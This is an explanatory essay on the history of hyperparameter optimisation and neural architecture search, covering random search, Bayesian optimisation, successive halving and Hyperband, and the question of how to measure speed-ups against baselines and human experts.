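# Neural architecture search and AutoML as a historical test of automated experiment efficiency

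## What automated search does and how its efficiency is measured

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is the use of programs to choose the models, settings or architectures that people would otherwise choose by hand. A neural network learns its weights, the numbers that determine its output, from data. Hyperparameters are the settings fixed before that learning starts, such as the number of layers and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). One complete choice of hyperparameters is a configuration. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the branch of AutoML that chooses the structure of the network. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) traces NAS to the late 1980s, though it drew wide attention only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le posted a paper in late 2016.

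AutoML programs find good configurations by running experiments, which take computing time. Their efficiency depends on how much more a machine can learn from a fixed amount of compute by choosing its experiments well. People who disagree about whether automated AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute disagree partly about the size of this gain. The record since about 2011 is a useful test because researchers ran a great many trials, scored them numerically and often published how much compute they used. The test is limited, however, because people designed nearly all the search spaces and most of the tasks were small.

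### The search loop

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest that shows the loop in its simplest form. The organisers gave each competing program a list of hyperparameters with a permitted range for each. For the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, the list had three entries, one of them a number between 1 and 1,000. The program proposed eight configurations, the organisers' software trained a model with each and sent back eight scores, and the program proposed eight more. After 16 rounds, or 128 trials, the best score counted. The programs never saw the data behind the scores, so they had only the ranges and the results so far to guide their proposals.

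Most AutoML methods are versions of this loop, but they differ a lot in how they use the scores. Random search draws configurations independently from a fixed distribution and uses the scores only at the end, to pick the best one. An adaptive strategy uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

For architectures, White and colleagues write the problem as follows. Given a set of architectures $\mathcal{A}$ and a compute budget, approximately solve

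$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that make the loss on the training data small for a given architecture $a$. The left-hand part is the search, which compares the trained networks on separate validation data. The search takes so much compute because every step includes a whole training run.

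### Training, validation and test data

Researchers need validation data because a network can memorise its training examples, so a good score on those is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. They usually take the validation set from the training set. In *BOHB*, for instance, Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018) set aside 5,000 of 50,000 training images for validation. In *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, Lindauer and Hutter (2019) ask researchers to use a third set, the test data, only for reporting the final result.

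Why a third portion? Because the search itself wears out the validation data. Suppose a program tries 100 configurations which all have a true error rate of exactly 5%, and scores each on its own 5,000 validation images. Chance alone will typically move each score by about 0.3 percentage points, and the lowest of the 100 will come out near 4.2%. The program reports 4.2%, new images give 5%, and the search has achieved nothing at all. (In practice the trials share one validation set, which ties their errors together and softens the effect.)

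An inflated score does no harm if the winner really is the best configuration. The search fails more seriously when it drops a better configuration for a luckier one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They define it as the test error of the program's current choice minus the lowest test error among all the choices it has held so far. They reanalyzed published tuning runs, excluding those where tuning had almost nothing to gain, and found no overtuning in about 60% of the rest. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. Overtuning was less of a problem with larger datasets and with repeated cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data used for validation and averages the scores.

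Three tests recur throughout the history of architecture search:

- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog and truck, and the usual score is test error, the share of the 10,000 test images that a model mislabels.
- ImageNet, in the form that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, document, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly.
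- Penn Treebank is a collection of Wall Street Journal text with 929,000 training words and 82,000 test words, according to *Multi-cell LSTM Based Neural Language Model* (2018), and the score is perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next word. If the model assigns probabilities $p(w_1), \dots, p(w_n)$ to the $n$ words of the test text, the perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p(w_i)\right)$. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* gives the example of a model that spreads its probability equally over 100 words, which has a perplexity of 100.

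Small leads on these tests may not reflect real improvements. At a 3% error rate, 10,000 test images leave a standard error of about 0.17 points, before counting seed noise (the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting weights and data order). A research community can also overfit a test set through repeated use, much as a single search overfits its validation set. Lindauer and Hutter observed that CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank still dominated after more than 300 NAS papers, which they likened to testing on a training set of two samples.

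### Where efficiency can come from

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any search into three parts. The search space is the set of allowed configurations. The search strategy is the rule for picking the next one. The evaluation, which the paper calls performance estimation, gives a configuration a score, in the simplest case by training it fully and checking it on validation data. Improving any of the three can yield more information per unit of compute. In methods that train many architectures jointly, the strategy and the evaluation are one process, but the division is good enough for identifying where a gain came from.

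A search program can choose better trials, so that it needs fewer of them, while the search space and the compute per trial stay the same. People usually mean this when they say a researcher has good taste in experiments.

A search program can reduce the compute each trial needs by training for less time, on part of the data, or with a smaller version of the model. It can also extrapolate from the early part of a training run, or reuse weights from networks it has already trained. All of these methods replace the full experiment with a proxy. Proxies tend to underestimate final performance, but this doesn't matter as long as they rank configurations in the right order. Elsken and colleagues cite evidence that the order can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full run.

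One way to make a search more efficient is to start from a better space. If most configurations in the space are decent, even a poor search method will return a decent one. People usually design the space, and White and colleagues note that most popular spaces were modeled on the best hand-designed networks in their field. Zoph and colleagues first searched over whole networks. After noticing that good hand-designed networks repeat certain patterns, they switched to searching for a small module, called a cell, and stacking copies of it. They estimated that the new search was seven times faster, and its results were better. Elsken and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller space, but the later search also used a different learning algorithm, so the sevenfold speedup doesn't measure the effect of the space alone.

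A good search space also has a drawback, because the program can only find what the space contains. Elsken and colleagues thought that searches over variations on known image classifiers were unlikely to find anything substantially better than those classifiers.

Two baselines that Lindauer and Hutter recommend help separate the three sources of a good result. Random sampling draws a single architecture and returns it, so its expected result is the average quality of the space. If it already does well, the result is mostly due to the space and the training recipe. Random search draws many architectures, evaluates them and keeps the best, so any improvement over random sampling comes from running more trials. Only what a method achieves beyond random search, with the same evaluation and the same compute, is evidence that the method chooses architectures well.

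The training recipe also affects accuracy, sometimes more than the architecture does. Lindauer and Hutter cite results from one popular search space on CIFAR-10, where a bundle of training improvements raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1. Papers that use different training recipes therefore can't be compared on architecture choice.

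### The speed-up factor

The natural summary of a gain in efficiency is the speed-up factor: the compute a baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the method under test needs. Writing $C(q)$ for the compute needed to reach quality $q$,

$$S(q) = \frac{C_{\text{baseline}}(q)}{C_{\text{method}}(q)}.$$

The alternative is to fix the compute and compare quality, as the 2020 contest did. The two methods can give very different impressions, because when extra trials improve quality only slowly, a tiny difference in quality can correspond to a huge difference in compute.

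Suppose a new program searches for an image classifier, and three rivals attempt the same task. Compute is measured in GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day).

| | Cost to reach 6% error | New program's speed-up | Cost to reach 5% error | New program's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 10 | | 20 | |
| Random search | 20 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| Earlier search method | 12 | 1.2 | 60 | 3 |
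| Human expert | 10 | 1 | 40 | 2 |

So is the program ten times as efficient, or no better than a person? Both, depending on the column and the row.

The row for the human expert baseline is the hardest to fill in accurately, because papers seldom list the runs that an expert tried and dropped. Yet the comparison with the expert matters most in practice. Turner and colleagues cite a survey of papers at two major conferences in 2019 and 2020, in which at least 80% of authors had tuned their hyperparameters but only 6 or 7% had used anything other than manual tuning, random search or a fixed grid of values.

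Weak baselines are also a problem outside AutoML, as recent work on optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights during training, shows. Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice for language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured speed-up by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. They found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make training twice as fast for a small model. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters (weights) the speed-up fell to about 1.1 times.

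That last figure doesn't hold for every method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a newer method that keeps a 20–30% speed-up at the same size, with a gap that grows as training gets longer. To address the baseline problem, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, asks that every method under comparison get a similar tuning budget.

A method's measured speed-up depends on the target chosen. In the invented table, random search does reasonably well when the target is 6% error and very badly when it is 5%. A similar effect appeared when Falkner and colleagues tuned six hyperparameters of a small network, using simulations built from earlier training runs. They compared random search with Hyperband, which draws configurations at random but stops the poor ones early, and with their own BOHB, which adds a statistical model to choose the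 configurations. For easy targets, reached early in the search, Hyperband was about three times as fast as random search, and BOHB was no faster than Hyperband. With a large budget, random search nearly caught up with Hyperband, but BOHB reached Hyperband's final result, a harder target, 100 times sooner.

A speed-up factor can be computed only if both methods reach the same quality. The same paper reports that BOHB reached a CIFAR-10 error of 2.78% in 33 GPU-days, while other architecture searches reached 2.4% in 2,000 GPU-days and 2.1% in 3,150. BOHB used 60 to 95 times less compute, but its result was worse and came from a smaller network, so we can't tell from these figures how much compute it would have needed to match the others.

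Lindauer and Hutter want papers to report the total time a method takes. If a method runs $k$ searches, each taking time $T_{\text{search}}$, and then spends $T_{\text{valid}}$ checking each of the $k$ winners, the total is $k \cdot (T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}})$, even if the paper presents only the best of them. Any time spent retuning the search method's own hyperparameters for a new dataset also counts. Hardware can distort comparisons too, since a method may appear twice as fast only because it ran on a newer chip.

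Their formula has no term for designing the search space. Suppose the invented program's 20-GPU-day search succeeded only after two failed searches of the same length, and that people had used 100 GPU-days on pilot runs while designing the space. The total is then 20 + 40 + 100 = 160 GPU-days. Random search used the same space, so its total rises from 200 to 300, and the program's speed-up over random search falls from 10 to about 1.9. The expert, who didn't need the space, used 40 GPU-days, so the program now uses four times as much compute as the expert. If ten such projects share the space, each accounts for only 10 GPU-days of the pilot runs, and the speed-up rises to 210/70, or 3. These totals exclude the designers' working hours, which have no conversion rate into GPU-days.

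## Random search and Bayesian optimisation, 2011 to 2015

Around 2011 most researchers tuned their models by combining manual search and grid search. They tried a few settings by hand and used the scores to narrow the ranges. Then they picked a handful of values for each hyperparameter and trained a model for every combination. Grid search needs almost no code, all its trials can run at once, and it works well for one or two hyperparameters. But each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials by the number of values tried for it. With two values each, seven hyperparameters already take 128 trials, and 32 take more than four billion.

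### Why a grid wastes trials

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, proposed keeping the ranges and dropping the grid, so that each trial draws its settings at random. They illustrate the reason with nine trials. Suppose a model has two hyperparameters, $x$ and $y$, and its score depends almost entirely on $x$:

$$f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) \approx g(x).$$

A three-by-three grid tests only three distinct values of $x$, each three times, with changes in $y$ that hardly matter. Nine random points test nine distinct values of $x$. If the good values of $x$ lie in a narrow band between two grid lines, the grid misses them no matter how many values of $y$ it tests.

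Bergstra and Bengio say that a function has a low effective dimension when only a few of the hyperparameters have much influence on the score. Random search is then as efficient as if it searched only those few. A researcher who knew which hyperparameters mattered could build a good grid for them, but the ones that mattered differed from dataset to dataset.

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with the results of a 2007 study by Hugo Larochelle and colleagues, who had tuned small neural networks with grids averaging 100 trials. The eight datasets held 28-by-28-pixel images of simple shapes or handwritten digits, with some of the digits rotated or set against a distracting background. Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 random configurations for each dataset and split them into small batches to see what a search of two, four or eight trials would typically find. With seven hyperparameters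 and roughly the same ranges as the grids, random search matched or beat them in eight trials, a speed-up factor of about 12.

They also tried a larger space of nine hyperparameters, which included several ways of preprocessing the images. Many of these made the results worse, so random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than it had in the smaller space.

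To check their explanation, they fitted a statistical model to the trials and measured how strongly each hyperparameter affected the score. Between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the dataset. The learning rate always mattered, while others, such as the number of hidden units, mattered only for some datasets. Two random trials often gave a reasonable result when only one or two hyperparameters mattered, but it took at least eight when three or four did.

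The twelvefold gain partly reflects how bad the grids were, but it also depends a lot on the search space. Bergstra and Bengio estimated that on the easiest dataset, between an eighth and a quarter of all configurations performed about as well as the best. No search method can do much better than random choice in a space like that.

### Random search against experts

The harder test used deep belief networks, an older kind of network whose layers are trained one at a time on unlabelled data before a final round of training with labels. A three-layer version had 32 hyperparameters. Larochelle's team had tuned these networks by hand with the help of small grid searches, using early results to decide what to try next, and averaged 41 trials per dataset. Bergstra and Bengio used 128 trials of random search per dataset.

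The paper's abstract reports that random search did statistically as well as the experts on four of seven datasets and better on one, which implies that it did worse on the other two. The body of the paper, however, lists eight datasets, and random search did worse on three. All three involved digits on a distracting background: random noise, photographs, and photographs with the digits rotated as well.

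Random search roughly matched the experts on quality but used about three times as many trials. On the noise backgrounds, the experts needed 13 trials to reach a result that random search failed to match in 128. Counted in trials, they were at least about ten times as efficient there. This slightly overstates their efficiency, since they had learned from tuning the same kind of network on other datasets. Bergstra and Bengio attributed the experts' advantage to their adaptive choices, which more than made up for the inefficient grids they used at each step.

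### The arithmetic of random search

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the space counts as good. One random draw misses it with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that the best of $n$ draws lies in the top fraction $q$ is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Random search needs at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95$ independent draws, which rounds up to 59, for a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration in the top 5%. For the top 1%, it needs 299.

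The number of hyperparameters doesn't appear in the formula because $q$ is a share of the draws rather than a distance. Adding ten hyperparameters that have no effect doesn't change $q$.

The catch is that "top 5%" is a rank within a space that somebody drew up. If training fails outright in 97% of the space, two-fifths of the top 5% are failures. And although the formula ignores dimension, the share of configurations that are actually good usually doesn't. Suppose a good result requires each important hyperparameter to lie in the right fifth of its range:

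| Important hyperparameters | Share of the space that is good | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1,871 |

Each further hyperparameter that matters multiplies the cost by about five.

In *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) gave random search 200 trials on a dataset of rotated digits over photographs. That was enough for a 95% chance of finding a configuration in the top 1.5% of the search space, but the best network still mislabelled 50.5% of the test images. Experts had reached 47.4% with 27 trials.

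### How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial

Bayesian optimisation, which dates from the 1970s, uses the results so far to choose each new trial:

1. Run a few random configurations and record their errors.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the error of any untried configuration $x$. The prediction has a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is typically small near configurations already tried and large far from them.
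3. Use the surrogate to score many untried configurations by how useful a trial of each would be, and pick the highest.
4. Train the real model with that configuration, add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 take seconds or minutes, while step 4 can take hours, so even a slightly better choice can save more time than the extra calculation takes.

The usual score in step 3 is expected improvement. Let $y^*$ be the lowest error so far. A trial that returns error $y$ improves on it by $y^* - y$ if $y$ is lower, and by nothing otherwise. If the surrogate's prediction follows a normal distribution, the average improvement is

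$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\max(y^* - y,\, 0)] = \sigma(x)\,\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability.

Suppose the best error so far is 20%, and the next configuration to run will be either A or B. The surrogate predicts 19.5% for A, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It predicts 21% for B, with a larger standard deviation of 3 points because nothing similar has run yet. For A, $z = 1$ and the expected improvement is $0.5 \times (0.841 + 0.242) = 0.54$ points. For B, $z = -0.33$ and the expected improvement is $3 \times (-0.123 + 0.377) = 0.76$ points.

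A has an 84% chance of beating the current best, but its likely gain is too small. The program therefore runs B, even though B will probably do worse than the current best. If B's result is 24%, the surrogate's uncertainty about that region falls, and the program probably runs A next.

### Gaussian processes, TPE and SMAC

The three best-known methods of the period all maximise expected improvement, but they use different surrogates.

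A Gaussian process treats the errors of any set of configurations as jointly normal, with a correlation that shrinks as the configurations get further apart. Each hyperparameter has its own length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation falls as that hyperparameter changes. A hyperparameter that hardly affects the error gets a long scale, so in principle fitting the length scales can reveal a low effective dimension.

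Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, improved Bayesian optimisation on real tuning problems. The standard correlation function assumed that error varied far more smoothly than it does, so they replaced it with a rougher one. They averaged expected improvement over many plausible length scales instead of using a single estimate. They also tried dividing expected improvement by predicted running time. When they tuned a model that finds patterns in protein-binding DNA, this version came to stop training at a looser tolerance while it explored the other settings. It needed more trials than the ordinary version but found good settings sooner because its trials were shorter.

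The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which Bergstra and colleagues introduced, works the other way round. Instead of predicting the error of a configuration, it asks which configurations are typical of low errors. It puts the best 15% of past trials in one group and the rest in another, and estimates how densely each group covers the space. Call these densities $\ell(x)$ for the good group and $g(x)$ for the rest. With $\gamma$ as the share of trials in the good group,

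$$\text{EI}(x) \propto \left(\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{g(x)}{\ell(x)}\right)^{-1},$$

so the best candidate is the one with the highest ratio $\ell(x)/g(x)$. If the best six of 40 trials all had learning rates near 0.01 and the other 34 were spread evenly, TPE will mostly propose rates near 0.01. The method copes naturally with settings that exist only sometimes, such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have two. It is also quick. After 200 trials TPE took about 10 seconds to make a proposal, against 150 for Bergstra and colleagues' Gaussian process.

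*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) introduced SMAC, which predicts how well a configuration will perform using a random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of past trials. SMAC uses the average of the trees' predictions as its estimate and their disagreement as the uncertainty. Trees handle unordered choices well, such as which of several algorithms to use. SMAC also tries some random configurations, so that the forest isn't trained only on those it already predicts will do well.

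Hutter and colleagues also built ROAR, a version of SMAC that compares configurations in the same way but picks them at random. Few comparisons from these years isolate the value of the surrogate as cleanly. Both programs had five hours to make a solver (a program for hard logical or mathematical problems) run faster. On one set of problems for a solver with 4 settings, SMAC cut the average solving time from 2.50 seconds to 0.177 and ROAR cut it to 0.180, so the surrogate added almost nothing. But on one set for CPLEX, a commercial solver with 76 settings, SMAC cut the time from 4.87 seconds to 1.20 and ROAR only to 2.81.

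Choosing well clearly helped in the larger space. But each solver run lasted at most five seconds, so five hours allowed thousands of runs, while someone tuning a neural network might manage a hundred.

### Early claims of beating experts

Bergstra and colleagues tested their two methods on deep belief networks, using the rotated digits and a second dataset, convex, where the task is to say whether a white shape is convex. These are the test errors of the best network each search found:

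| Search | Trials | Convex | Rotated digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Experts | 82 and 27 | 18.6% | 47.4% |
| Gaussian process | 200 | 16.7% | 47.1% |
| TPE | 200 | 14.1% | 44.6% |

(In their discussion they give random search 17% on convex, which would put it level with the Gaussian process.)

TPE clearly beat the experts on final quality. Part of its lead may come from the search space, because Bergstra and colleagues let TPE move outside the original ranges but kept the other two programs inside them. Neither method reached the experts' own result faster than the experts did. Bergstra and colleagues say both got there within 80 trials, and call them slightly less efficient than manual search. On the rotated digits, where the experts used 27 trials, the methods may have needed up to three times as many. The programs did keep improving after the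 experts had stopped, using five GPUs for about 24 hours per dataset.

The result on CIFAR-10 drew the most attention. Alex Krizhevsky had carefully tuned a three-layer convolutional network (the standard type for images) to 18% test error, which matched the best published result for training without altered copies of the images. Snoek and colleagues kept his architecture but used their Gaussian-process method to choose nine hyperparameters, which reduced the error to 14.98%.

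A three-point improvement on 10,000 test images is far more than noise, and the winning configuration didn't look like something a person would have tried next. Its learning rate was about a hundred times smaller than Krizhevsky's, and it penalised large weights in the second layer about ten times less than in the first. The program therefore found something that an expert had missed. Snoek and colleagues don't say how many trials Krizhevsky ran, so we can't calculate a speed-up over the expert. They also left random search out of this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the surrogate and how much from running more trials over wide ranges.

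In their other experiments they did compare the method with trying grid points in random order, and the method was considerably more efficient. Those problems had only three hyperparameters each. On a standard test function with two inputs, their method also needed fewer than half as many evaluations as TPE, although TPE had ranked higher on the 32-dimensional problem.

### The objection from doubled random search

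By 2016 some researchers doubted that surrogate models helped much in larger search spaces. Kevin Jamieson, Ameet Talwalkar and others compared SMAC, TPE and random search on 117 tuning problems with an intrinsic dimension of about 15. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) recall in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* that the Bayesian methods beat random search on average rank, but lost to random search run at twice the speed.

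If random search overtakes a method when given twice as many draws, the method's speed-up factor over random search is below two. The best of $n$ random draws lies, on average, at the top $1/(n+1)$ of the space, so going from 200 draws to 400 moves it from about the top 0.5% to the top 0.25%. The surrogates typically gained less than that over random search, even after learning from several hundred scores. However, average rank doesn't measure the size of each win, so a method could lose narrowly on most problems and win by a lot on a few.

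Jamieson and Talwalkar think Bayesian optimisation works well up to about five dimensions, provided the error varies smoothly. A Gaussian process uses its first 10 to 20 trials, at near-random points, just to estimate its own settings, and the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with dimension. With few trials in a large space, nearly every candidate is far from any point already tried, so the predictions are about equally uncertain everywhere and expected improvement barely distinguishes between candidates.

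Not everyone accepted this. Ahmed, Shahriari and Schmidt (2016) contrasted the 117-problem result with the experience of practitioners, who often found Bayesian optimisation much faster than random search. Both can be right, because the speed-up depends on the target. A surrogate model can save few evaluations when a tenth of the configurations are good enough, but many when only one in a thousand is. Results from the 2020 contest described by Turner and colleagues favoured Bayesian optimisation.

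Doubling the draws is also relatively easy. Random trials don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with idle machines can run them all at once, whereas an adaptive method has to wait for results or choose with less information. Early stopping can also provide the extra trials without extra compute. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) used this approach and reported speed-ups of more than tenfold over Bayesian methods on some problems.

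## Stopping poor experiments early, 2015 to 2018

Standard Bayesian optimisation learns only from finished runs, so it uses as much compute on a bad configuration as on a good one. Yet many bad configurations can be recognised very early in training. For example, a network whose learning rate is far too high may still do no better than chance after several passes over the data. From 2015, Kevin Jamieson, Ameet Talwalkar and their collaborators chose configurations at random and worked on stopping the bad runs sooner.

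(In most of machine learning, early stopping means ending a run once its score has levelled off. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) uses the name early discarding for the practice described here, which drops a losing candidate without waiting for that point.)

### Successive halving

Jamieson and Talwalkar took successive halving, an algorithm that Zohar Karnin and colleagues had published in 2013 for a different statistical problem, and applied it to hyperparameters:

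1. Draw $n$ configurations at random and divide the budget equally between $\log_2 n$ rounds.
2. In each round, train all the remaining configurations for the same length of time.
3. Score them on the validation data and drop the worse half.
4. Repeat until one is left.

With eight configurations and 24 epochs in total (an epoch is one pass over the training data), each of the three rounds uses eight epochs. All eight configurations train for one epoch, the best four for two more, and the best two for another four. The winner has then trained for seven epochs, compared with three if the epochs had been split equally among the configurations.

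Jamieson and Talwalkar also worked out when this beats an equal split. Let $\nu_i$ be the loss that configuration $i$ eventually reaches, with $\nu_1$ the lowest. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the most by which any configuration's loss after $t$ epochs can differ from its final value. Configuration $i$ is certain to look worse than the best one when

$$\gamma(t) < \frac{\nu_i - \nu_1}{2}.$$

Call the time this takes $t_i$. It is short for a terrible configuration and long for a close rival. An equal split has to train every configuration for as long as the closest rival needs, so in the worst case it costs $n \cdot t_2$. Successive halving needs at most about

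$$2 \log_2(n) \left( n + \sum_{i=2}^{n} t_i \right),$$

which depends on the average $t_i$ instead of the largest. In one example with evenly spaced final losses, Jamieson and Talwalkar put the comparison at roughly $4n \log_2 n$ against $n^2$. For 1,000 configurations, that is a factor of about 25.

Nobody knows $\gamma$ in practice, so successive halving may drop a configuration that would have recovered. The paper proves, however, that successive halving can't do much worse than an equal split.

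In a film-recommendation problem with 64 configurations, the equal split took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach a given error. With 100 configurations of a support vector machine, both the equal split and a rival algorithm that drops one configuration at a time took more than ten times as long. The rival needed about as many training steps as successive halving, but for 100 configurations it computes 5,050 validation scores instead of 201, and the scores in this problem were slow to compute.

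### Hyperband's several brackets

Successive halving requires the user to choose how many configurations to start on a fixed budget. A budget of 100 epochs, for example, could start 100 configurations at one epoch each or ten configurations at ten epochs each. Many short trials work better when quality shows early and good configurations are rare, while fewer, longer trials work better when good and bad configurations take many epochs to tell apart. The user usually doesn't know which case applies.

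Hyperband, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries several answers in turn. It takes two inputs: $R$, the most training any one configuration may get, and $\eta$, the reduction factor. Let $s_{\max}$ be $\log_\eta R$, rounded down. Then for each $s$ from $s_{\max}$ down to 0, Hyperband runs one bracket:

1. Draw $n = \left\lceil \frac{s_{\max}+1}{s+1}\, \eta^s \right\rceil$ configurations at random.
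2. Train each of them for $R\,\eta^{-s}$ units.
3. Keep the best $1/\eta$ of them and raise their training to $\eta$ times as many units.
4. Repeat step 3 until the survivors have had $R$ units.

Hyperband's first bracket stops configurations most aggressively, and its last bracket is random search. Hyperband then returns the configuration with the lowest validation loss it has seen.

Li and colleagues work through an example with $R = 81$ epochs and $\eta = 3$. The table shows how many configurations each bracket trains for each number of epochs.

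| Training length | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 | Bracket 3 | Bracket 4 | Bracket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 81 | | | | |
| 3 epochs | 27 | 27 | | | |
| 9 epochs | 9 | 9 | 9 | | |
| 27 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| 81 epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Epochs if each round starts afresh** | 405 | 324 | 243 | 324 | 405 |
| **Epochs if runs resume** | 297 | 243 | 189 | 270 | 405 |

(The middle brackets are smaller than the formula implies. It would start them with 34, 15 and 8 configurations.)

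The five brackets start 128 configurations and train ten of them to the end. If every round retrains its networks from scratch, the total is 1,701 epochs, equal to 21 complete trainings. Saving the partly trained networks and resuming them reduces the total to 1,404 epochs, or about 17 complete trainings.

With the compute for 21 full trainings, random search has a 19% chance of trying at least one configuration from the top 1% of the space. Hyperband's 128 draws raise that chance to 72%. Hyperband still has to keep the good configuration when it samples one, and in the first bracket it must do so based on a single epoch of training.

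The example comes from tuning LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. Li and colleagues ran each bracket separately, as well as the full Hyperband algorithm, 70 times each. The second bracket did best, Hyperband came close, and both beat random search.

### How much Hyperband gained

The main experiments tuned eight hyperparameters of the image network that Snoek and colleagues had used. The datasets were CIFAR-10, the rotated digits over photographs, and SVHN, a collection of about 600,000 house-number images. Li and colleagues repeated each method ten times, with a budget of 50 full trainings each time. Besides the usual Bayesian methods, they included a version of SMAC that stopped a training run when its predicted learning curve (its score plotted against training time) looked poor.

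The comparison also included random search with double the budget, and only Hyperband and SMAC with early stopping consistently beat it. Hyperband was over 20 times faster than ordinary random search, while SMAC with early stopping was at most 7 times faster. Hyperband's first result, after the equivalent of five full trainings, was often about as good as the other methods' results after 50.

Hyperband chooses all its configurations at random, so the whole twentyfold gain came from using less compute on the bad ones. The gain over a human expert would probably have been smaller, because a person can also stop a run that is going badly.

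SVHN was the exception. Hyperband found a good configuration sooner there, but the ordinary Bayesian methods were competitive and SMAC with early stopping beat Hyperband, so choosing configurations well evidently still helped.

On CIFAR-10, Hyperband's best configuration had a test error of 17.0% after a longer final training run. That is slightly better than Krizhevsky's 18% and worse than the 15.0% Snoek and colleagues reported. However, Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 15.0%, even with the settings Snoek's team sent them, which casts some doubt on the most famous early win over an expert.

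The possible speed-up has a ceiling. The most aggressive bracket examines $R$ configurations for the price of $\lfloor \log_\eta R \rfloor + 1$ full trainings, so if training time is proportional to the resource, Hyperband can beat random search by at most

$$\frac{R}{\lfloor \log_\eta R \rfloor + 1}.$$

This is about 16 in the worked example and about 50 in the image experiments. Li and colleagues did measure a speed-up of 70 on another classifier, where the resource was the amount of training data. Training time grew with the square of that amount, so small trials were especially quick. On a problem with only three hyperparameters the speed-up was 6, since random search needs few trials to cover such a small space.

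Hyperband's results were much weaker on the 117 tabular problems, where doubled random search beat both Hyperband and the Bayesian methods. Each search had one hour and covered 110 hyperparameters, including the choice between 15 types of classifier. The Bayesian methods did better on test error than Hyperband, which did better than ordinary random search, but nearly all the differences from random search were below half a percentage point.

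Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the experimental set-up. Many of the datasets were so small that starting a run took about as long as training, and on the large ones only a handful of configurations could be tried in the hour. On the 21 datasets where using an eighth of the data made training at least three times faster, Hyperband came first, though it beat doubled random search by only a very small margin.

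### Slow starters and crossing curves

Early stopping can discard a configuration that starts slowly but would end up the best. Suppose configuration A has an error of 30% after one epoch, 20% after nine and 18% after 81, while B has 45%, 22% and 12%. B ends up better, but it overtakes A only after the ninth epoch. A bracket that drops two-thirds of its configurations after one epoch will probably drop B.

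Hyperband's later brackets are partly meant to protect configurations that start slowly. In the worked example, though, only 11 of the 128 configurations train for at least 27 epochs before their first comparison. If slow starters are rare in the search space, Hyperband may never sample one in the brackets that would have kept it.

For some hyperparameters, trials on small samples mislead in a predictable way. Li and colleagues give the example of maximum tree depth in a random forest. The right depth grows with the amount of data, so a trial on a small sample favours trees that are too shallow for the full dataset. They suggest tuning the minimum number of examples per leaf instead, because its best value depends less on the amount of data.

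In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) studied curves that plot error against the amount of training data, for 24 mostly classical learning algorithms on 72 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved, meaning that more data significantly increased the error at some point or that the gains failed to diminish steadily. They then ran successive halving on two groups of five algorithms. It almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently.

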